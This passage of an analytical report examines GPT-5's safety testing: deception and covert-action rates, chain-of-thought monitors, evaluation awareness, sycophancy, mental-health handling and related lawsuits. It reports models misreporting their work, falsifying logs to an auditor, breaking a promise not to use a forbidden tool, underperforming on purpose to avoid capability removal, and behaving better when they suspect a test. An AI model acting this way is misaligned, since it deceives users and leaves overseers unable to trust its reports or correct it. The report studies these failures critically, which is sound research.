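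OpenAI moved towards METR's position more than a year later. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI now tests a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) before staff can use it, and monitors the model closely afterwards.

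METR also changed its approach. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes examining a developer's internal incidents, whether its internal AI agents could cause serious harm unnoticed, and how much automation is speeding up its research. All three require access to the developer's daily work, which METR did not have in its three weeks with GPT-5.

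## Tests of deception by OpenAI and Apollo Research

METR found no clear evidence that gpt-5-thinking was deliberately failing its tests. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, measured more broadly how often the model misleads people. They tested for misreporting its own work to a user, such as claiming to have finished a task it hadn't, and for covert action, in which the model secretly breaks its instructions or hides or distorts information that someone needs.

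Misreporting happens often and is usually minor. Covert action worries safety researchers more because it could let a capable model undermine the people supervising it. Under OpenAI's framework, neither behavior could have blocked the release by itself.

### Training on impossible tasks

OpenAI calls an answer deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. GPT-5's predecessor, o3, sometimes claimed to have taken actions it had not taken, or made up past experiences. Reinforcement learning can teach this behavior when a grader can't distinguish a finished task from a convincing claim to have finished it, because both earn the same reward.

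To counter this, OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting it could not do them. Some were programming tasks with an obstacle the model could not remove, such as missing network access. In others, OpenAI disabled the model's web browsing or made it return errors. In the rest, OpenAI removed something the model needed, such as the picture a user was asking about.

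OpenAI then measured how often each model gave a deceptive answer in similar situations:

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% | 64% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% | 82% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% | 90% |

These are large improvements, and in the programming test they covered 10 of the 11 types of obstacle. But gpt-5-thinking still gave a deceptive answer to about one in six programming tasks.

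Each of these tests closely resembles one of the three kinds of training task, and OpenAI doesn't say how much they differed. A fourth test, AbstentionBench, came from outside researchers and contains questions that are too vague to answer or have no answer. gpt-5-thinking recognised 53% of the cases where it should have declined, compared with 44% for o3. The smaller gain suggests that the effect of the honesty training carried over only partly to other situations. But this test is also harder in a different way, because a model can easily detect a missing image but may lack the knowledge to spot a false assumption in a question.

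### Monitoring realistic conversations

OpenAI also checked for deception in a large set of conversations representative of real use. An automated monitor read the models' chains of thought, which could show, for example, that a model had not opened a web page it claimed to have read. The monitor flagged 4.8% of o3's answers and 2.1% of the answers from a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking.

At that rate, the monitor would flag 21,000 of every million reasoning answers, compared with 48,000 for o3. On an internal set of deceptive and honest conversations, the monitor's precision was 81% and its recall was 84%. If both figures also held for real use, the number of deceptive answers per million would be

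21,000 × 0.81 / 0.84 ≈ 20,000

About 17,000 of the flags would be correct, and the monitor would miss another 3,000 deceptive answers. If flags occur independently, someone who asked gpt-5-thinking 33 questions would have about a 50% chance of getting at least one flagged answer.

As with the biology monitor, the precision figure may not hold in real use. If the deception monitor wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, the true rate of deception would be about 13,000 per million for gpt-5-thinking and 46,000 for o3, a more than threefold improvement rather than a little over twofold. If there are no false alarms, the rate for gpt-5-thinking would be 25,000 per million. The finding that gpt-5-thinking deceived users less than o3 is therefore more certain than the exact rate.

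Many of these cases are minor, and OpenAI did not say how many were serious. gpt-5-thinking did worse than o3 in only one category, leaving out citations when its instructions required them, and often there was no relevant source to cite. Falsely claiming to have tested software could do more harm.

The monitor also covered only the reasoning model. OpenAI acknowledged that models without a readable chain of thought may have similar problems, which are much harder to study. It therefore published no comparable rate for gpt-5-main, which answers most questions in ChatGPT.

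### Whether the written reasoning is informative

The monitor works only if the chain of thought reveals what the model is doing. At release, OpenAI said it had kept the reasoning as faithful and readable as possible, but it did not add a systematic test of this to the system card until April 2026.

The added test uses 13 evaluations in 24 environments. A monitor's score combines how often it detects a given property when the property is present and how often it correctly rules the property out when it is absent. If the score is the product of these two rates, a monitor that catches 80% of misbehaviour and clears 90% of harmless runs gets 0.72, and one that flags everything gets zero. On average, gpt-5-thinking's reasoning was easier to monitor than o3's. Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only the model's actions and final answers.

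OpenAI also tested whether the model could control its chain of thought when a user told it how to reason. Like o3, it had little ability to do so. This result makes it less likely that the model could deliberately hide its intentions, and supports OpenAI's use of the monitor in August 2025. The test can't rule out that the model sometimes acts for reasons that don't appear in its chain of thought.

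### Apollo's tests of covert action

Apollo ran 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments and more than 4,600 samples. An environment is a staged situation in which the model has instructions, tools and a reason to deceive someone. Apollo designed the environments to provoke deception, so the deception rates do not predict how often the model deceives people in ordinary use.

OpenAI's system card reported that gpt-5-thinking acted covertly in about 4% of runs, compared with 8% for o3 and 28% for the helpful-only version of gpt-5-thinking. Apollo, which had limited access to the model's private reasoning, found that the model reasoned deceptively before acting covertly, so these cases were not simply careless mistakes.

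In a later analysis, Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, the organisation revised the rates:

| Model | System card | Apollo's later analysis |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | About 4% | 2.46% |
| o3 | 8% | 5.12% |
| gpt-5-thinking, helpful-only | 28% | 28.36% |

Apollo attributed the lower rates to a stricter definition of deception in one environment, the Impossible Coding Task, which tests whether a model falsely claims to have completed an impossible task. The new definition cut gpt-5-thinking's rate there from 57% to 2.1%. Because the overall rate is an average of 24 environments, that change alone is enough to lower it by about two percentage points, so the overall rate is sensitive to how deception is defined. The comparison with o3 depends less on the definition, since gpt-5-thinking's rate was about half of o3's in both analyses.

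The high rate for the helpful-only version suggests that gpt-5-thinking deceives less mostly because of its safety training. Some capability tests relied on helpful-only versions, and a model that deceives might also fail those tests on purpose. Nothing published suggests that this happened in the biology tests, which gave the model no obvious reason to fail. But OpenAI did not report checking the model's reasoning on those tests for deliberate failure.

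### The falsified logs

Apollo's Log Falsification evaluation shows how much the wording of an instruction matters. The model takes safety measurements for an organisation and reports them to an auditor. The readings exceed a permitted limit, and an honest report could lead regulators to shut the organisation down. In one version, the model's goal is to keep an aircraft in service.

With an ordinary statement of the goal, gpt-5-thinking falsified the readings 3.4% of the time. When Apollo added that this was the model's "only goal" and its "sole measure of success", the rate rose sixfold, to 20.7%. Apollo also recorded how often the model repeated the lie when the auditor questioned it:

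| Model | Lied, ordinary goal | Lied again in the audit | Lied, strong goal | Lied again in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 3% | 3% | 21% | 18% |
| gpt-5-thinking, helpful-only | 93% | 93% | 99% | 99% |

On this test, gpt-5-thinking did clearly worse than its predecessor, o3. OpenAI did not mention this when it discussed the example in the system card. The lower overall deception rate shows that gpt-5-thinking was more honest than o3 on average, but it was much less honest in at least one situation.

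When its instructions set a strong goal, the model usually justified lying by reasoning that the goal overrode its default policy of honesty. It deceived the auditor on behalf of the organisation that had given it the task, so this doesn't show that it had a hidden aim of its own. The risk is still practical, because a business could easily write similar instructions without intending the model to lie. With an ordinary goal, the model's justifications were often convoluted. For example, when reporting a refrigerator's temperature, it invented a backup refrigerator and made up a reading for it.

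Apollo also found that the model sometimes broke an explicit promise not to use a forbidden tool. In other runs, it deliberately underperformed on a test to avoid having its capabilities removed.

### When the model suspects a test

A model that behaves well only when it thinks someone is testing it would look safer in evaluations than in use. Apollo therefore used o3 to search gpt-5-thinking's reasoning for signs of evaluation awareness, and a single relevant remark was enough to count. Its later analysis distinguished two kinds:

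- Grader awareness is reasoning about the purpose of the environment or which behaviour earns a reward. It appeared in 48.0% of runs.
- Alignment-evaluation awareness is reasoning that the environment is a test of honesty, ethics or alignment. It appeared in 14.4% of runs, and Apollo counts it as a subset of grader awareness.

Small inconsistencies can reveal to a model that it is being tested. According to *You can't eval GPT5 anymore*, a post about simulations run by the testing company Andon Labs, OpenAI's API gives GPT-5 models the real date. In a simulation set in August 2026, gpt-5-mini detected that its system date was in September 2025.

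OpenAI reported in the system card that gpt-5-thinking showed less awareness of being evaluated in the runs where it acted covertly. OpenAI interpreted this as some evidence that the model behaves better when it suspects a test. If so, the low rates of deception would be partly due to unrealistic tests, and the model could be less honest with real users.

A correlation alone can't establish this, because the environments differ. Some are obvious tests of honesty, in which a model is likely to mention a test and also unlikely to lie. Others look like ordinary work and contain more temptation. The following invented figures show how this can create a misleading pattern:

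| Environment | Covert actions in runs that mention a test | Covert actions in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious honesty test | 1 of 50 (2%) | 1 of 50 (2%) |
| Ordinary-looking coding task | 2 of 5 (40%) | 38 of 95 (40%) |
| Both together | 3 of 55 (5%) | 39 of 145 (27%) |

Within each environment, mentioning a test makes no difference. When the two are combined, runs that mention a test look five times safer.

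Apollo found something similar with GPT-5. Across 3,110 samples, awareness of an alignment evaluation had a weak but statistically significant correlation with covert action (−0.051). The correlation was generally not significant within individual environments, except in a test of secret rule-breaking, where runs with awareness were more likely to be covert (0.271). Apollo noticed that the model reasoned about the ethical conflict in more depth when it broke the rule, which may explain both why it deceived and why it mentioned a test.

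Apollo concluded that the correlation was not clear evidence that GPT-5 behaves better when it suspects a test. The online system card still contained the original interpretation after OpenAI's April 2026 update.

Even if the original interpretation were right, voiced awareness would have little effect on the overall rate. Alignment-evaluation awareness appeared in 7.2% of covert runs and 14.4% of all runs, so the covert rate in runs without it was (1 − 0.072) / (1 − 0.144), or about 1.08, times the average. Multiplying Apollo's overall rate by this ratio would raise it only from 2.46% to about 2.7%.

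Grader awareness, by contrast, appeared in 72.4% of covert runs but only 48.0% of all runs, so runs that contained it were nearly three times as likely to be covert as runs without it. Differences between environments could explain this too. These calculations cover only awareness that the model wrote down, and Apollo still could not rule out that GPT-5 behaves better in its evaluations than elsewhere.

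### Training against scheming

Six weeks after the release, OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) described experiments with Apollo on GPT-5's predecessors o3 and o4-mini. Scheming means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. The researchers taught versions of both models to read and reason about written principles before acting. The principles forbid covert action and strategic deception, and require the model to report violations and ask people for help when it can't comply.

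The training reduced covert actions in staged tests about thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Separate researchers had built the test environments, which differed from those used in training. But on a set of realistic chat conversations that might lead a model to deceive, the rate of deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%.

OpenAI could not fully explain why the improvement in chat was so much smaller, and the two tests measure different things. One possible reason is that the training also made the models more likely to recognise a test. GPT-5 showed a similar pattern, improving greatly in situations OpenAI had staged and roughly twofold in realistic conversations.

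For o3, the researchers could test cause and effect by editing the model's reasoning partway through a run. Covert actions became more common when they removed remarks about being in an evaluation, and less common when they inserted such remarks. This shows that awareness of being evaluated can make a closely related model look safer, but the size of the effect could differ for GPT-5. The investigation predates GPT-5, so OpenAI may have known about the effect before the release, although the public did not.

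The absolute rates are unreliable, so a comparison of two models in one analysis is more trustworthy than a single rate. The study put o3's covert-action rate at 13%, compared with 8% in the GPT-5 system card and 5.12% in Apollo's later analysis, though the study and the system card both describe 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. OpenAI did not explain the difference, which could come from changes to the model, the environments or the grading.

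### How models learn to think about tests

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) traces this reasoning back through o3's training. It uses "metagaming" for any reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight outside the task's scenario. During part of o3's capabilities training, before any safety training, alignment-evaluation awareness on Apollo's tests rose from 2% to 20.6%. The model had not trained on those tests, so it had not simply learned to recognise them. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase either, because metagaming also rose in environments where reasoning length stayed about the same.

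A likely explanation is that thinking about what a grader wants helps a model earn rewards in many kinds of training, but this thinking does not necessarily make the model better behaved. In one test, o3 learns that scoring well will prevent its deployment. Metagaming in this test rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of runs between the end of capability training and o3's release, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

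The opposite happened in Log Falsification. Metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, so safety training seems to have almost eliminated o3's lying on this test. The helpful-only version of gpt-5-thinking lied about as often as the early o3, but the finished gpt-5-thinking still lied in a fifth of runs with a strong goal. Its safety training evidently worked less well here than o3's had.

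OpenAI and Apollo could not tell whether o3 had stopped metagaming in Log Falsification or had only stopped writing about it. It is also hard to tell what a model believes from what it writes. For example, models sometimes use "evaluation" and "training" interchangeably. METR had noticed that GPT-5 attributed tests to the wrong organisation, but the model seems to use "Redwood", the name of one safety organisation, for nearly anything connected with AI safety or evaluation.

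### Awareness that models don't mention

Later research suggests that counting remarks about tests misses much of what models can detect. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined the internal activity of six open models for a pattern that separated test questions from ordinary conversations. Given a random test question and a random conversation, the pattern at the best point in each model correctly identified the test question more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness of a test. The pattern's strength also barely predicted which answers would mention one.

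This finding is limited because the test questions and conversations also differed in subject and style, which a model can detect without recognizing that it is being tested. The researchers built their measure from matched pairs of prompts to reduce this problem.

Hidden awareness of being tested matters only if it changes behaviour. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use a particular programming convention more often in tests than in ordinary use. When they suppressed every detectable remark about tests in one model's reasoning, the model still used the convention 7 percentage points more often in tests. In a smaller model the gap was 65 points. A model's behaviour can therefore depend on whether it is in a test even when its reasoning never mentions one. But because the models were trained to do this, the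 study doesn't show how often it happens naturally.

*Value Leakage* (2026) studied a task in which models' own values bias their answers. Adding a sentence saying the model was being evaluated greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models tested. This supports the concern that tests make models look better than they are.

The effect does not always go in that direction. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* warns that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it thinks there are no real consequences. What the model thinks a test is for also matters. According to *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, one open model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it described a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described the request as a test of its boundaries. Forkast reported that in about 70% of the runs where a later OpenAI model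 tried to game one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, the model was completely wrong about which behaviour Apollo was measuring.

Apollo's deception rates for GPT-5 could therefore be too low or too high. The experiments on o3 make an underestimate more likely, but no fixed adjustment for the model's awareness of being tested can correct the rates.

Evaluation awareness continued to cause problems in tests of later models. In November 2025, Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* described models searching their test environment for files with names like "grader.py". In February 2026, Apollo Research declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to its *Scheming research*. Heidari and colleagues explain that the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. Apollo had been willing to draw conclusions about GPT-5, in which awareness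 was frequent but much less consistent.

The UK AI Security Institute later tested whether four leading models, including GPT-5, would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. It found no confirmed case of sabotage, which is mildly reassuring about GPT-5. However, as in Apollo's tests, models may recognize that the situation is staged. Two of the Claude models in the institute's research could distinguish tests from real use when asked.

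### Testing on real conversations

By 2026, OpenAI had measured how well one of its models could recognise staged tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own earlier runs as tests or real use. It labelled 99.99% of runs from a set of scheming tests as tests, and wrongly labelled 5.38% of real conversations the same way. During the runs themselves, it spontaneously mentioned being in an alignment test in 26.8% of the scheming tests and 0.018% of real conversations.

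The first figure measures what the model can detect when asked, so it doesn't mean the model was thinking about tests in nearly every run. Still, it shows that staged tests look very different from ordinary use. The classifier relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or requests to create a particular file.

OpenAI's alternative is to take real conversations, remove the older model's last answer and have the new model write a replacement. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of these simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI reported that its estimates of misbehaviour rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

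The method can also find problems that nobody has designed a test for. GPT-5.1, a successor to GPT-5, sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. OpenAI found that simulated conversations would have revealed this before release, and later added the behavior to the deception checks it had introduced with GPT-5. But the company's forecast of how often GPT-5.4 would do the same was 21 times too low.

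OpenAI's August 2025 check of realistic conversations was an early step in this direction. It is better evidence than Apollo's tests of how often gpt-5-thinking misled ordinary users, though not of what the model might do under pressure. OpenAI says simulated conversations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. They would probably miss a rare but serious deception, so they can't replace tests like Apollo's.

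## Tests of everyday harms and users in distress

Most harms a chatbot can cause are less severe than a biological attack but far more common. It may give wrong medical advice, agree with a delusion or write a threatening message on request. Tests for severe harm reveal almost nothing about these failures. If one conversation in 100,000 goes badly wrong, a red teamer will probably never see it, but a service with hundreds of millions of users will produce many of them every day.

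The Preparedness Framework does not cover these harms. OpenAI tested for many of them separately and published results, but it did not name a score that would have stopped the release.

### Hate, sexual content and other disallowed answers

OpenAI's policies forbid its models from producing certain content, such as hate speech or advice on committing crimes. Recent models scored almost perfectly on its older test of these policies, so the test was no longer useful. For GPT-5, OpenAI also used a harder set called Production Benchmarks, made up of long, realistic conversations in several languages. An AI grader checks whether each answer breaks the policy.

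On this set, gpt-5-thinking generally matched or beat o3. The fast model, gpt-5-main, did significantly better than GPT-4o on requests for help with violent and nonviolent crimes, an improvement OpenAI credits to safe-completions, but significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and exploitative sexual content.

OpenAI played down both declines. It noted that o4-mini scored about as low on hate speech, at 72.4%, but this is a weak defence because gpt-5-main replaced GPT-4o. On sexual content, OpenAI's researchers read the offending answers and judged them to be of low severity. That is a better reason, though only OpenAI's staff made the judgement. gpt-5-main also scored lower in three other categories, including sexual content involving minors. OpenAI attributed those differences to noise because they were not statistically significant. It may be right, but a non-significant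 result does not rule out a real decline.

OpenAI promised improvements, particularly in the two areas with significant declines. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the fast model of 15 August with an update of 3 October. The score for exploitative sexual content rose from 78.5% to 91.0%, but the score for threatening hate speech rose only from 78.0% to 79.1%.

In another test, OpenAI added known jailbreaks to forbidden requests. The table gives the share of answers that broke its policies:

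| Subject | gpt-5-main | GPT-4o | gpt-5-thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent crime | 6.6% | 6.3% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Violence | 5.2% | 4.5% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 2.2% | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Sexual content | 3.3% | 3.9% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

gpt-5-main was about as easy to jailbreak as GPT-4o, and on nonviolent crime it failed 13 times as often as gpt-5-thinking. The reasoning model's safety results are therefore a poor guide to the fast model's.

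In a blind comparison, the specialists who tested for help with planning violent attacks rated gpt-5-thinking safer than o3 65% of the time, with a 95% interval from 64% to 67%. OpenAI attributes this to safe-completions and to the level of detail in the answers. The comparison does not measure how useful either model would be to an attacker.

### Factual errors and health advice

To measure factual errors, OpenAI took prompts representative of real ChatGPT use and had an AI grader with web access check the claims in each answer. The share of claims containing an error was 26% lower for gpt-5-main than for GPT-4o, and 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3. In the same comparisons, gpt-5-main gave 44% fewer answers with at least one major error, and gpt-5-thinking gave 78% fewer.

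Human checkers agreed with the grader on 75% of claims. When OpenAI examined the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to be right about errors the humans had missed. OpenAI also used o3 to grade answers to two public sets of open-ended questions, and found that gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3. As the grader, o3 would probably miss more of its own errors than gpt-5-thinking's, so this comparison is more likely to understate the improvement than to exaggerate it.

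The gains were much smaller on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that the models answered without web access. gpt-5-main had a hallucination rate of 47%, compared with 52% for GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking had a rate of 40%, compared with 46% for o3. ChatGPT users normally have web search, so these rates overstate how often it misinforms them, but they show how unreliable the models' memory still was. The October update raised the fast model's rate to 52%, the same as GPT-4o's.

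Health is one of the most common uses of ChatGPT, and GPT-5 handled health questions much better than earlier models. On the hard version of HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, gpt-5-main scored 25.5%, compared with zero for GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking scored 46.2%, compared with 31.6% for o3. OpenAI also reported that errors in potentially urgent situations fell more than fiftyfold from GPT-4o to gpt-5-thinking, and more than eightfold from o3. The comparison with o3 is fairer because both are reasoning models, while GPT-4o is an older fast model.

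### Sycophancy

A sycophantic model tells people what they want to hear. In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. For GPT-5, the company scored how sycophantic the model's answers were in realistic conversations and used the scores as a reward signal in training.

On a fixed set of messages likely to provoke sycophancy, GPT-4o scored 0.145, gpt-5-main 0.052 and gpt-5-thinking 0.040, where lower is better. OpenAI had trained the GPT-5 models against a score of this kind, so they were likely to do well on a similar test. OpenAI's early live tests are more convincing. In random samples of real answers, sycophancy was 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users.

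OpenAI called the live figures preliminary. It gave no margins of error and did not say how common sycophancy had been before, so outsiders cannot work out how many sycophantic answers remained. An average over all conversations can also hide the dangerous ones, because agreeing with someone who believes aircraft are stealing their thoughts could do far more harm than overpraising a poem.

### What OpenAI could not yet measure

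At release, OpenAI had no mature test for how its models treat users in distress. The system card describes emotional dependency and other forms of distress as areas still under research. OpenAI wrote that they were important but hard to measure, partly because "their prevalence currently appears to be low". It was asking clinicians and human-computer interaction researchers how to define a concerning conversation and test for it.

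Before the release, Microsoft's AI Red Team spent several weeks testing successive versions of gpt-5-thinking with more than 70 of the company's security and safety experts. Automated tools added almost a million hostile conversations. The team found the model qualitatively safer than o3 on frontier harms, such as malware and weapons, and on content safety. The vast majority of attempts to get explicit hate speech, graphic violence or sexual content involving children failed.

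Microsoft's third area was psychosocial harm, which includes emotional dependency, harmful advice and crisis handling. Microsoft found that gpt-5-thinking could improve at detecting and responding to "some specific situations" in which a person seems to be in mental or emotional distress. OpenAI said it had seen similar results with its earlier models, but it published no numbers and did not describe the situations. Microsoft's finding also concerns the reasoning model, while an upset person writing in everyday language may well have reached gpt-5-main.

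OpenAI therefore knew of a weakness in GPT-5 when it released the model, but could not yet say how large the weakness was. Its list of changes made before launch did not include a fix for it.

### How many people this concerned

The first changes came within weeks. On 2 September, OpenAI announced parental controls and a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models (*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, 2025). By the end of the month, it was testing a system that could switch models for a single message on an emotional topic, according to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT (reproduced in Willison, 2025). On 3 October, OpenAI updated the fast model.

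OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) gave the first estimates of how many users were affected. In a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, though the three groups overlap.

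These percentages look negligible until one multiplies them by the more than 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week. For psychosis or mania, as The Daily Aus calculated, the result is

0.0007 × 800,000,000 = 560,000 people a week.

The true number could be quite different. As with the biology monitor, false alarms matter because real cases are rare. OpenAI warns that it has to tolerate some false alarms. If the detector wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, about 400,000 of the 560,000 would be false alarms. The detector will also have missed some people.

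The estimate counts people who show signs of distress, and many of them would have been unwell even without ChatGPT. Estimating harm would also require knowing how often the model answered them badly and what happened next. OpenAI published how far the rate of bad answers had fallen but not the rate itself.

### The August model and the October update

OpenAI also scored the two versions of the fast model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about each subject. The first two columns of figures show the share of answers that met OpenAI's standards. The last column shows its estimate of how much less often ChatGPT failed to meet them in real use after the changes.

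| Subject | August model | October update | Fall in substandard answers in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% | 92% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | About 80% |

The August model in this comparison is the version of 15 August, eight days after the launch. OpenAI did not yet have tests for delusions or emotional reliance when it released that version, so it ran them afterwards.

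OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models got wrong, which lowers the scores of any existing model. A score of 27% therefore does not mean that the model mishandled three-quarters of its conversations with people in psychosis. If two equally good models each mishandled 10% of difficult conversations, though not the same ones, a test built only from the first model's failures would score the first at zero and the second at about 90%. OpenAI drew on the failures of its models in general, so the distortion was probably milder than this, but it still favours the newer model.

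The estimates from real use avoid that problem. A fall of 65% means that the August model gave substandard answers nearly three times as often as its replacement, and a fall of 80% means five times as often. For two of the three subjects, the tests showed a larger improvement than the estimates from real use. According to the addendum's more exact scores, failures fell by 90% on the delusion test and by 95% on the emotional reliance test. On self-harm and suicide, test failures fell by about 61%, slightly less than the estimate from real use.

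Both kinds of evidence depend on OpenAI's definition of a good answer. The company wrote detailed guides to desirable and undesirable behaviour, then used them both to train the update and to judge it. The results show that the October model follows the guides much better than the August model did. They do not show whether the guides describe what helps a person in crisis, and for that judgement OpenAI relied on more than 170 clinicians.

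Some of these clinicians rated answers without using the automated grader. They found that the October update gave 39% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o on mental health, 52% fewer on self-harm and suicide, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, compared with about half the time for two people guessing at random between "desirable" and "undesirable". However, they did not compare the update with the August model, and OpenAI published no clinical comparison of the August model with GPT-4o, so its figures don't show whether the launch made ChatGPT safer or more dangerous for people in distress. The drop in sycophancy is indirect evidence that it became safer.

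Even with these limits, the comparison shows that much of the August model's weakness was fixable. OpenAI reduced substandard answers by well over half in the eight weeks after launch, using methods it already had or could quickly develop, and it could have done at least some of this work before launch. OpenAI acknowledged the gap in its testing when it added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for future releases.

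### The tests on a second try

Two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) scored the same models again and included gpt-5-thinking for the first time. GPT-5.1 Instant was the next version of the fast model.

| Test | August fast model | gpt-5-thinking | October update | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 25.1% | 46.6% | 94.4% | 88.3% |
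| Emotional reliance | 68.8% | 81.2% | 98.6% | 94.5% |
| Self-harm, stated intent | 89.3% | 95.9% | 89.3% | 90.9% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 85.8% | 97.9% | 94.3% | 95.0% |

The August model's score on emotional reliance rose from 50.7% to 68.8% with no change to the model, so the test must have changed. On conversations in which people state an intent to harm themselves, the October addendum had reported an improvement from 87.4% to 93.3%, but in November both versions scored 89.3%. The large gain on mental health remained, while the smaller gains may depend on which conversations OpenAI included.

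gpt-5-thinking failed more than half of the mental health conversations, which fits what Microsoft had found before the release. It still did better than the August fast model on all four tests, so OpenAI's September plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models made sense at the time. After the October update, the fast model was much the better of the two on mental health.

OpenAI said in November that these test conversations are close to a worst case. They are typically very long, and their earlier turns contain bad replies from past models, so the new model has to depart from what it appears to have said already. The danger is realistic, since a delusion can build up over weeks of chat, but these conversations are far from average. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored slightly worse than gpt-5-thinking on the emotional reliance test, but early measurements with real users showed an improvement,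 in which OpenAI had high statistical confidence.

A lower score on these tests did not necessarily stop a release. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant even though it failed about twice as many mental health conversations as the October update, and promised to keep investigating. Long conversations also remained a problem. In May 2026 OpenAI said that recognising risk that becomes clear only over time was "a difficult, long-term challenge". Its work on such risks covered self-harm and harm to others, and it was considering similar methods for biology, where its safeguards also depend on noticing a pattern across many messages.

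### The states' lawsuits

In 2026, American states began suing OpenAI over harms of this kind. Florida sued on 1 June. On 12 June, New York's attorney general subpoenaed the company on behalf of 42 states, asking about sycophancy among other topics, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026). On 14 October, eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits. They mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about products that were harmful, especially to children, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence.

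OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

These suits are weak evidence about GPT-5. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) states that five of the people in its cases used GPT-4o. They include Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, months before GPT-5 came out, and the Tumbler Ridge attacker, whose second account OpenAI had failed to detect. The complaint's claim that safety testing was rushed through in one week when it needed months is also about GPT-4o. The complaint also cites a study in which researchers posed as teenagers and received plans for drug use and self-injury. That study apparently tested GPT-4o too, since it was reported the day before GPT-5's release. For several other incidents, the complaint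 doesn't name the model.

Florida mentions GPT-5 mainly when discussing advertising. It objects that Altman promoted the model as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", and argues that OpenAI's advertisements do not tell people that ChatGPT can be wrong. OpenAI's own tests support the point about accuracy, since the fast model gave false answers to nearly half of the SimpleQA questions without web search.

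## How closely the tested models matched what users received

ChatGPT users in August 2025 got answers from several models, depending on which one the router chose and how many messages they had already sent. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) observes that OpenAI's presentation of GPT-5 makes it unclear what counts as the model, because it combines routing, safety mechanisms and reasoning options in the same product. A safety test examines one model on particular settings, so its result applies only when users got a similar model and settings.

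### Users, limits and access to reasoning

Three days before the release, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that the service was on track to reach 700 million weekly users, up from 500 million at the end of March (Willison (2025) reproduces the post). Not all of these users got GPT-5 on 7 August. Altman posted that day that 20% of paying users had it, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe a slow rollout to everyone who was logged in. People who used ChatGPT without logging in didn't get a GPT-5 model until 22 October.

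Free users could send ten GPT-5 messages every five hours, according to BGR's *GPT-5 Is Available For Free To All ChatGPT Accounts*. They could also select GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning model, for one message a day. Plus subscribers, who paid $20 a month, got 80 GPT-5 messages every three hours and 200 GPT-5 Thinking messages a week.

Before GPT-5, ChatGPT had already been switching users from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 mini when they reached their limit since May, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Someone using a free account around the clock could send at most about 48 messages a day to the full-size models.

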